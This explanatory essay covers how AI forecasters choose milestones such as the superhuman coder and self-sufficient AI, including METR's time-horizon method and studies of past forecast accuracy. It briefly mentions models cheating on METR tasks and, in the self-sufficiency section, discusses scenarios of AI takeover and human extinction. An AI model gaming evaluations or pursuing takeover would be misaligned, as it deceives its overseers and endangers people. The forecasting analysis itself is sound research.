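# How near-term AI forecasts choose and justify milestone capabilities that do not yet exist

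## What a milestone forecast claims

An AI forecaster picks a level of capability that no existing system has, known as a milestone, and estimates when some system will first reach it. Many current milestones concern the work of AI companies, such as an AI that could do all of a company's programming or replace its best researchers. Forecasters care about these because automating AI research and engineering (AI R&D automation) could make later advances arrive sooner. Some of the forecast dates are now very close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

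### Two kinds of claim

The most familiar claim in the field is that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, will arrive by some year such as 2030. People disagree about what AGI is, so the claim is less definite than the date makes it sound. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of six levels, from no AI to superhuman, and rated ChatGPT "emerging", but they did not settle which tasks a tester should use, or how many. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people.

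The disagreement began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's co-founder Greg Brockman held that one could now speak of AGI, though he called the concept fuzzy and even "spiritual", as Ballerano (2026) recounts in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* Someone who had predicted "AGI by 2030" could therefore claim success four years early. A critic could cite the charter to dispute that, and nothing in the prediction would settle the matter. The prediction also does not specify whether the forecaster thinks the event 55% or 95% likely, or whether a war or a new law would excuse a miss.

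*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the scenario AI 2027, estimates when the leading AI company will internally develop a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does all of the company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. The forecast is conditional on no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious break in supply chains. It spreads probability over the possible dates, and Eli Lifland's overall forecast has a midpoint of 2030 and a range from 2026 to beyond 2050.

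That wording makes the forecast specific in several ways. An auditor with access to the company could check whether its AI does the coding, and the word "internally" means that the event may happen months before the public hears of it. If a government halts development, the forecast lapses and counts as neither right nor wrong. The probabilities are harder to test. Lifland's range includes both 2028 and 2045, and a single outcome can rarely refute a forecast this wide. A run of outcomes can count against a forecaster, for instance if the truth keeps falling outside ranges that should contain it four times in five.

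### Median, mode and interval

Forecasters summarize a probability distribution with a few numbers, which readers often confuse with one another. The invented forecast below has roughly the same shape as Lifland's.

| Year of arrival | Probability of arrival in that period | Probability of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 16% | 26% |
| 2028 | 12% | 38% |
| 2029 | 8% | 46% |
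| 2030 | 6% | 52% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 38% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, here 2030, when the running total passes 50%. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, and here it runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050. Under this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year, with a 16% chance, but the milestone will probably arrive later because 74% of the probability lies after 2027.

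The lopsided shape is typical because a milestone cannot arrive before today, while delays have no upper limit. Lifland and Jurkovic's inputs have the same skew. For one remaining piece of the work, making the AI fast and cheap enough, they give a median of 4 months and an 80% interval of half a month to 30 months. The interval extends 3.5 months below the median and 26 months above it.

Coverage of AI 2027 shows this confusion between a most likely year and a median. In all the models behind the scenario, 2027 was among the most likely years for a superhuman coder, and the scenario followed that date. Lifland's overall median was 2030, Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, and that of three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was 2033. When the group published longer estimates at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) described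 a prediction of 2027 that had slipped by about three years. The same article quoted a post on X in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, explained the revision and noted that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The group also issued a correction to press coverage, saying that its members had never been confident that AGI would come in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. The newspaper had some basis for using 2027, since that year is in the scenario's title, but comparing a most likely year with later medians makes the revision look larger than it was.

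### Milestones and proxies

Forecasters judge how close a superhuman coder is by using a proxy, a quantity they can measure today that stands in for progress toward the milestone, because no superhuman coder exists yet to examine. The milestone has either happened or not, even if the proxy rises gradually for years.

Proxies in use include coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, and the revenue of AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a third, the share of real research tasks at the company that its AI agents finish on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company estimates that this share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

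The hard part is knowing which value of the proxy corresponds to the milestone. The best-known proxy is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. By August the same forecasters had grown more doubtful. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they did not know what time horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an AI that a company values above all its human programmers. Even a precise measurement of the proxy can therefore leave the date of the milestone very uncertain.

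### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that private philanthropies provide most of its funds and that AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four steps of the measurement.

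METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they work through a set of tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a computer can score.

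METR then gives the AI systems the same tasks. It connects each model to software that lets it use tools, runs it six times on every task, and checks the runs for cheating, meaning that the model earned the score without doing the work.

Next comes a curve. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success to near-certain failure as tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time for a task, the estimated probability of success is

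p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls off and *h* is the length at which it passes one half.

The last step is to read the time horizon off the curve. At *t* = *h* the formula gives exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve equals 0.8, which is *h* / 4^(1/β). With β equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Requiring a higher success rate always gives a shorter horizon, so readers need the percentage to interpret a time horizon.

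Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% values:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has a horizon of at least 16 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a horizon of about 4 hours for the same model at 80% success.

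The newest of these numbers are also the least certain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 hours to 66. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to place it on the curve, and METR (2026) conceded in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few left. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This threshold reflects the limits of the tests and does not show the longest tasks the models can handle.

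METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

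People also misread the unit. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the AI works alone, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The task lengths are also closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who knows the project would need. METR expects horizons on other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

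Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of around 16 minutes in OpenAI's own research, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and on tasks of around nine minutes at Google. Naam puts the gap between these task lengths and METR's at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. METR measures task length somewhat differently, by timing generally skilled people, and a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times faster, but that is not enough to explain either gap.

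METR has since widened its tests. Its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new set has much longer tasks and more that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

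### Who makes the forecasts

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, is the group's executive director, and Lifland leads much of the modeling. The group publishes its definitions and parameters, so outsiders can see which assumption produces which date.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, states forecasts as percentiles. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon measured for any model was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The forecast could be judged so soon because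 it predicted a proxy.

These forecasters are not independent of one another, so when several shorten their estimates in the same month, they may all be reacting to one document. The AI Futures Project has its office one floor above METR's and relies heavily on METR's measurements. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the project's sharp revision of November 2026 rested mainly on a METR report about the pace of progress at Anthropic, and that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

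Estimates also come from expert surveys, which put the same questions to large numbers of AI researchers and report the spread of the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, pools its users' probabilities on questions with written rules for deciding the outcome. AI companies announce targets, which state what a company intends, usually without a probability. Building AI that can do AI research remains a firm goal for the large companies, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. The critics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

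Any two of these sources can be safely compared only when they refer to the same event. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi complains that people in the debate of November 2026 mean different events, then disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the probability of the group's own milestone, AI that fully automates AI research. The group thinks this is likely in 2027, while thezvi puts the chance at somewhat under 50%.

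### From a capability to a dated story

AI 2027 and its successors start with one capability, coding, which the forecasters chose because they expect it to speed up everything after it. They define it precisely enough that someone could recognize its arrival, tie it to a measurement such as the time horizon, and then estimate the gap between scoring well on tidy tests and doing the real work of a company. Next they extend the forecast to later milestones, such as AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and present the result as a story with dates. Finally, they check the story against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure that their preliminary analysis in July raised to about 75%.

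## Whether a capability nobody has built can be forecast

When the superhuman coder will arrive depends on research that nobody has done yet. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that predicting such discoveries is logically impossible, however good the data. If they are right, no measurement of today's AI could support a forecast of the arrival date.

### The argument from unknown discoveries

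In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against the view that history follows laws scholars can use to predict its future course. His main target was Marxism. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge influences human history and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

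Popper's argument depends mainly on the claim that we cannot predict the growth of scientific knowledge, which he thought convincing in itself. If knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made part of the discovery. Popper also held that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. A machine that worked out today what it would conclude next year would already have reached that conclusion.

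To predict a radically new invention in full, a person must already have the idea for it. Alasdair MacIntyre gave this argument its best-known example in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because describing it amounts to inventing it.

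The same chapter lists three more obstacles. People cannot predict their own choices, rivals have reasons to mislead one another, and accidents change the course of events. All three affect the date of an AI milestone, which depends on what a few competing companies decide to build and how much they spend on it.

### What the argument leaves standing

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper makes future knowledge unpredictable only by definition. He defines it as knowledge that people lack now and will have later, so nobody can have any of it today. This doesn't show that nobody can predict what later scientists will accept, since a correct prediction would fall outside the definition. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know answers they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't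 show that the exam contains any questions whose answers the students don't know. The article still predicts that unforeseen discoveries will shape history, as they have in the past, and disputes only that logic proves this.

The article also mentions, without relying on it, that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television before they could build a set. They predicted a function, sending moving pictures over a distance, and left the design to others. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could likewise have predicted a way to move a heavy stone with a tenth of the effort of dragging it, without describing a wheel.

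Forecasts of AI milestones predict what a system will do, so a forecaster can state one in full without knowing how to build the system. The definition of a superhuman coder, for example, covers the work it does, its speed and its cost, but not its design.

The argument is a stronger objection to forecasting the date. If existing methods can reach the milestone with more computing power and data, a forecaster can try to estimate how much more is needed. But if the milestone requires an idea that nobody has had, the forecaster cannot examine the idea to see how hard it is to find, and can only make a statistical guess. A field that has produced an important new method every few years may well produce another, just as an insurer expects a certain number of fires without knowing which houses will burn. Such a guess should come with a wide range.

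Popper also argued that natural science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow." Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, while human society has none of these properties. AI forecasters make their claims more modest by attaching conditions, but they still have no law for deriving a date from those conditions.

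### Four grounds for expecting a function

Without a design, a forecaster needs another reason to expect people to achieve the function. Four kinds of reason are common, and good forecasts usually combine several.

If something in nature already performs a function, that is an existence proof that the laws of physics allow it. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and human programmers and researchers show that matter can be arranged to write software and do research. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler argued from the example of living cells that machines could build things molecule by molecule. He answered the objection that heat would shake such machines into uselessness by saying that the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations.

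An existence proof shows that a capability is possible, but not when it will be built. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Humans already showed that such work was possible, just as they do now, but machines still could not do all of it by 1985. An existence proof also covers only what the example can do. Drexler conceded that his proposed machines would differ from anything found in cells, so he needed a separate argument that engineers could improve on biology, as cars outrun cheetahs. Similarly, people prove that human-level programming is possible, but not that a machine can reach the speed and cost that define a superhuman coder.

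A forecast can rest on a trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. This pattern, known as Moore's law, let people predict the power of chips that nobody yet knew how to make. Popper's objection to relying on trends is that, unlike laws, they last only while the conditions behind them do, so a trend needs to be explained before anyone can rely on it.

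Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared several rules for predicting what a technology will cost. If *y* is the cost of one unit, the generalized form of Moore's law makes it depend on time *t*, while Wright's law makes it depend on *x*, the total number of units ever produced:

Moore: log y = a + b·t

Wright: log y = a + b·log x

Wright's law predicted best across 62 technologies, but Moore's law was close behind because production often grows exponentially. If the log of cumulative production, log *x*, rises by a fixed amount *g* every year from log *x*₀, Wright's law for cost *y* becomes log y = (a + b·log x₀) + b·g·t, which is a straight line in time. The two laws then give the same forecast, and past data cannot show which one is correct. If production growth slows, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's. A forecaster who plots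 AI performance against time faces the same difficulty, because spending on AI has risen along with performance.

A trend in one quantity can also fail to predict the capability that people care about. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* reports that around 1990 the IBM researcher Patrick Arnett extended the trend in transistor size and found that it reached the atomic scale in about 2020. Chips kept shrinking for decades, but in 2020 the wires on the most advanced ones were still roughly 30 nanometers apart, or about a hundred atoms.

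Drexler used the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of what known physics would permit with tools that nobody has yet. Its model is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who developed the theory of space rockets at the start of the twentieth century. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler describing the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law".

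Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation shows how this works:

Δv = u·ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed a rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after burning its fuel. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometers per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometers per second. The rocket must then weigh roughly 8.5 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out, which is difficult but possible, especially with several stages. An engineer could do this calculation decades before anyone could make the tanks and engines. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), engineers at the time lacked the skill to fabricate large aerospace vehicles. The method gives a lower bound on what future technology can do, because later engineers may find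 something better than the design in the calculation.

Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation does not give a date for spaceflight, and the first satellite flew in 1957, more than half a century after his work. Drexler and co-authors admitted in the Foresight Institute chapter that technology timetables "can't be calculated from the laws of nature". They pointed to Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, which were workable in theory but which the machine shops of their day could not make. Drexler nevertheless gave a date in *Engines of Creation*, predicting that molecular assemblers would sweep the world within ten to fifty years. Forty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose one. AI forecasters are worse placed than Tsiolkovsky in one respect, because nobody has an equation for calculating research ability from computing power.

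An intention backed by resources can support a forecast of a capability nobody has built. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the moon before the end of the decade, and Congress funded the effort. Anyone who predicted the landing in 1962 could have cited the budget as evidence, and the landing took place in July 1969. AI companies' targets offer the same kind of support for forecasts of AI milestones.

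Money and determination do not always produce the intended capability. Drexler cited Japan's "fifth generation" computer project as a sign of how fast technology moves. The project aimed to build computers that could reason and converse. The Japanese government spent about $400 million on it and ended it in 1992 with its most ambitious goals unmet. The moon program started from physics that engineers understood, while the Japanese researchers had to discover how reasoning machines might work. An intention is therefore weakest as evidence when a project still needs an unknown idea, which is also where Popper's argument applies most strongly.

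### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Erich Jantsch's *Technological Forecasting in Perspective*, a 1967 study for the OECD, distinguishes two ways of forecasting, which correspond to trends and intentions. Exploratory forecasting starts from present knowledge and projects where it is likely to lead. Normative forecasting starts from a future goal or need and works backward to the steps that would have to come first. Calling a forecast "normative" does not imply that its goal is morally right. John Vanston, chairman of the consultancy Technology Futures, similarly distinguished "extrapolators" from "goal analysts".

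A forecast can be hard to tell apart from a plan, as with Moore's law. It began as an extrapolation, but from the early 1990s the American chip industry, later joined by others abroad, published roadmaps that turned it into a schedule. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and testing equipment from different companies, and no supplier gains much by being ready years before the rest. The roadmaps showed all of them what the next generation would require and when, and marked in red the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Suppliers then directed their research at those problems. Chipmakers treated the date as a deadline because they expected their competitors to meet it.

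The long success of Moore's law is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because thousands of engineers were working to keep chips on the predicted trend. Their coordination also had limits. In the mid-2000s, heat problems almost stopped the decades-long rise in clock speeds, even though transistors kept shrinking.

AI forecasts could have a similar effect by attracting money and talent to the milestone they describe. The mechanism is less direct, because the roadmap worked by listing parts, and nobody can list the parts of an AI researcher. Publishing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. Vanston notes that the best forecasts often fail because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. If a government restricted AI development after reading a frightening scenario, the scenario's dates would be wrong.

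### How well past forecasts did

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned, is the largest check of long-range forecasts against outcomes. Mullins's team took 769 forecasts about subjects including technology, population, energy and the economy from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Each forecast looked at least ten years ahead. The team could establish what had happened for 435 of them and used 423 in the statistics.

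A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the predicted interval. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Where a forecaster had given a range, the team used the range. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Forecasts | Success rate | Average error, where the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
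| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 5.4 years |
| Judging a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | about 10 years |
| Random guessing | – | 21% | – |

Measured trends did better than expert opinion in these numbers, but the comparison is imperfect. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 study by the research organization RAND, and about half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. Population changes slowly, so the trend forecasts may have done better partly because their subjects were easier to predict.

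Mullins also concludes that every method beats guessing, but the test cannot support this. Its null hypothesis was that each method was at least as good as guessing, to be rejected only if the results were bad enough. Experts scored 17%, against 21% for guessing. With so few forecasts, that difference could be chance, so the hypothesis was not rejected, but this does not show that the experts did better than guessing.

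The 21% success rate for guessing depends on how the team defined a guess. It assumed that predictions were spread evenly from 1 to 36 years ahead and that events could fall anywhere in a 59-year period. An average prediction, about 18 years ahead, has a window of some 11 years, or roughly a fifth of that period. If the team had allowed events to fall anywhere within a century, guessing would have scored closer to 11%, and every method would have looked better by comparison. Luke Muehlhauser called this baseline unconvincing in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy.

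Success rates barely changed with the length of the forecast, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 and 37% for longer periods. But the rule gives a 30-year forecast a window three times as wide as a 10-year one, so longer forecasts could miss by many more years and still succeed as often. Mullins also found that forecasters were no more likely to be early than late, but that calculation covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. It leaves out many predictions of things that never happened.

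*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same group, covered only technology and included shorter horizons. Of nine attributes examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, and forecasts more than ten years ahead did worse than shorter ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. For a milestone forecast, this suggests asking experts whether an AI can ever do the job and using measurements to estimate when.

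Forecasts about computers did better than others in that study, but the data did not show why. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found the same pattern in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of one hundred innovations "very likely" before the end of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. Futurists who grade themselves report higher scores. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, reports scores of 67% for its author and colleagues and 78% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

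Muehlhauser reviewed this literature and concluded that past exercises provide little evidence either way about whether such forecasts can be accurate. Old forecasts are often too vague to check, or concern quantities that nobody recorded. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether a wrong forecast was made confidently or as a long shot. Usually there is no simple alternative method to compare the forecasts with, and few forecasters had much reason to be accurate. Studies are rarely designed to show why one method did better, and their questions may not resemble the ones that matter now.

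The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults by asking experts precise questions about world politics and scoring the answers. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy fell toward chance on longer-range forecasts, but by less than the common claim that it reaches chance after five years would suggest. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, in which specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders.

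The classic study of AI predictions is *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They used 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever decade it came from. This is what one would expect if people had little evidence about the date and chose a comfortable distance. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and amateurs gave similar answers, but in 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake. They agreed that the column they had used did not record who was an expert.

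Some recent forecasts have instead underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent past records gave a 2.3% chance. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One event cannot show that forecasters now generally underestimate the pace of progress, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that predictions about AI always err toward optimism.

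Research on forecasting methods has lagged behind their use. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2024) set out to review the evidence on extrapolating technology trends and found little or no earlier attempt to do so systematically.

### A target described by comparison with people

Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a reference class of similar cases. They have not agreed on a reference class for an AI that replaces the best human researchers. It could be past predictions of human-level AI, many of which gave dates that were too early; large, well-funded engineering programs, which include both the moon landing and the fifth generation project; or recent tests of AI, which systems have often passed sooner than expected. Each choice leads to a different date, and because the event has never happened, no count of past cases can show which class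 is right.

The milestone also does not specify which problems remain to be solved. The engineers of the moon program could list theirs, including the heat shield, the guidance computer and the meeting of two spacecraft in lunar orbit, and track their progress as the list got shorter. "As good as the best researchers" specifies only a level of performance, so forecasters have to estimate the remaining distance from proxies such as the time horizon.

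Defining a milestone by comparison with people can also leave it as vague as AGI. The 1964 RAND study included a forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. A computer defeated the world chess champion in 1997, so the forecast came true if chess is enough, but failed on a stricter reading.

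## Why forecasters pick one capability over another

Forecasters can avoid the vagueness of "high-IQ machines" by naming a more definite capability, but they have many to choose from. AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of the critics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points to a list of more than 20 definitions of AGI and related concepts. The reason for the choice matters because predicting when AI will speed up research is different from predicting when it could survive without people.

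### Coding, because it would speed up the rest

The AI 2027 forecasters chose coding because they expect a superhuman coder to speed up AI progress substantially, as they explain in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the Alignment Forum version of their timelines forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who helped write the scenario, describes gradual improvement in 2025 and 2026 and puts the turning point in 2027, when coding agents become good enough.

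AI companies improve their models largely by writing and running software. OpenAI describes researchers designing a change, writing tests to judge it, building the infrastructure to try it at scale, catching bugs, and adding the ideas that work to a main training run. An AI that did the programming would shorten many of these steps, and the improved models could then program even better. An AI that did all of a law firm's work might be just as valuable, but it would not speed up AI development much.

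For the same reason, AI 2027 follows its coding milestone with an AI that can do the research as well. If programming takes half of the researchers' time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other half still takes as long as before, so research goes only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and limited computing power may also slow them down.

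Choosing coding makes the forecast harder to compare with others. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the forecasting firm FutureSearch quotes a reader who points out that superhuman coding is not the same as AGI, so market forecasts of AGI are only a rough check on the scenario. The choice also relies on the claim that better coding would speed up AI research. If computing power or real-world data sets the pace of that research, a superhuman coder would matter greatly to programmers but have much less effect on when later milestones arrive.

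### Self-sufficient AI, because extinction would require it

In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, proposed the "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone for that work. Such a population consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, and it could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Robots would have to repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. The population could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, which would fit more copies on the same hardware. After that, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power sources.

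AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop running. This links the milestone directly to human extinction, though not to every kind of disaster. AI systems might control the world while still relying on people for physical work, so Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

Self-sufficiency depends on how people use AI as well as on what AI can do. The milestone would not be met if AI could run power plants through robots but people kept doing the job themselves. Cotra calls this mix of technical and economic questions "a feature rather than a bug". Cotra expects AI companies, chipmakers and their equipment suppliers to race to automate once AI can handle every step of its own production, and expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption within the industry by no more than a couple of years. Someone who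 expects a delay of decades disagrees with Cotra about the future rather than about the meaning of a word, and a milestone that covered only capability would hide that disagreement.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI will exist. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives a median of 50 years, less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

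Lee mainly argues that machines spread slowly through the physical world even after they work. Six years earlier he had watched small robots deliver lunch at a university and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then. The robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee thinks they needed no major breakthrough. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype of a humanoid robot to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones, and he doesn't think a good prototype exists yet. Today's robots lack the sense of touch and fine control of a human hand. A robot would also cost too much to use if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

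Lee also raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this know-how, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Cotra also suspects that control software limits robots more than their bodies do, and that very intelligent systems might bypass robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines.

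The debate supports Cotra's case for the milestone. Both debaters agree on what the event would be and disagree about robot hands, repair costs and know-how, all of which people can investigate. Both would change their minds if humanoid robots improved much faster or slower than they expect. The drawback is that self-sufficiency would come late. Cotra thinks weaker versions, such as how many people a given AI population still needs to keep it running, will be more useful for policy. Cotra's guess for today is tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough for an AI takeover.

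### Coding again, because it has the best data

Forecasters also favor capabilities they can measure. Of the milestones in AI 2027, coding has the best measurements, including METR's time horizons. A critic could object that forecasters focus on capabilities that are easy to measure even if others matter more.

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, sets four requirements for a milestone. It should be clear and easy to evaluate, indicate real effects on the economy and society, address the question of interest directly instead of through a proxy, and rule out trivial solutions. An example of a trivial solution is the book that a simple program called Racter "wrote" in 1984, which found a publisher mainly because its author was a computer.

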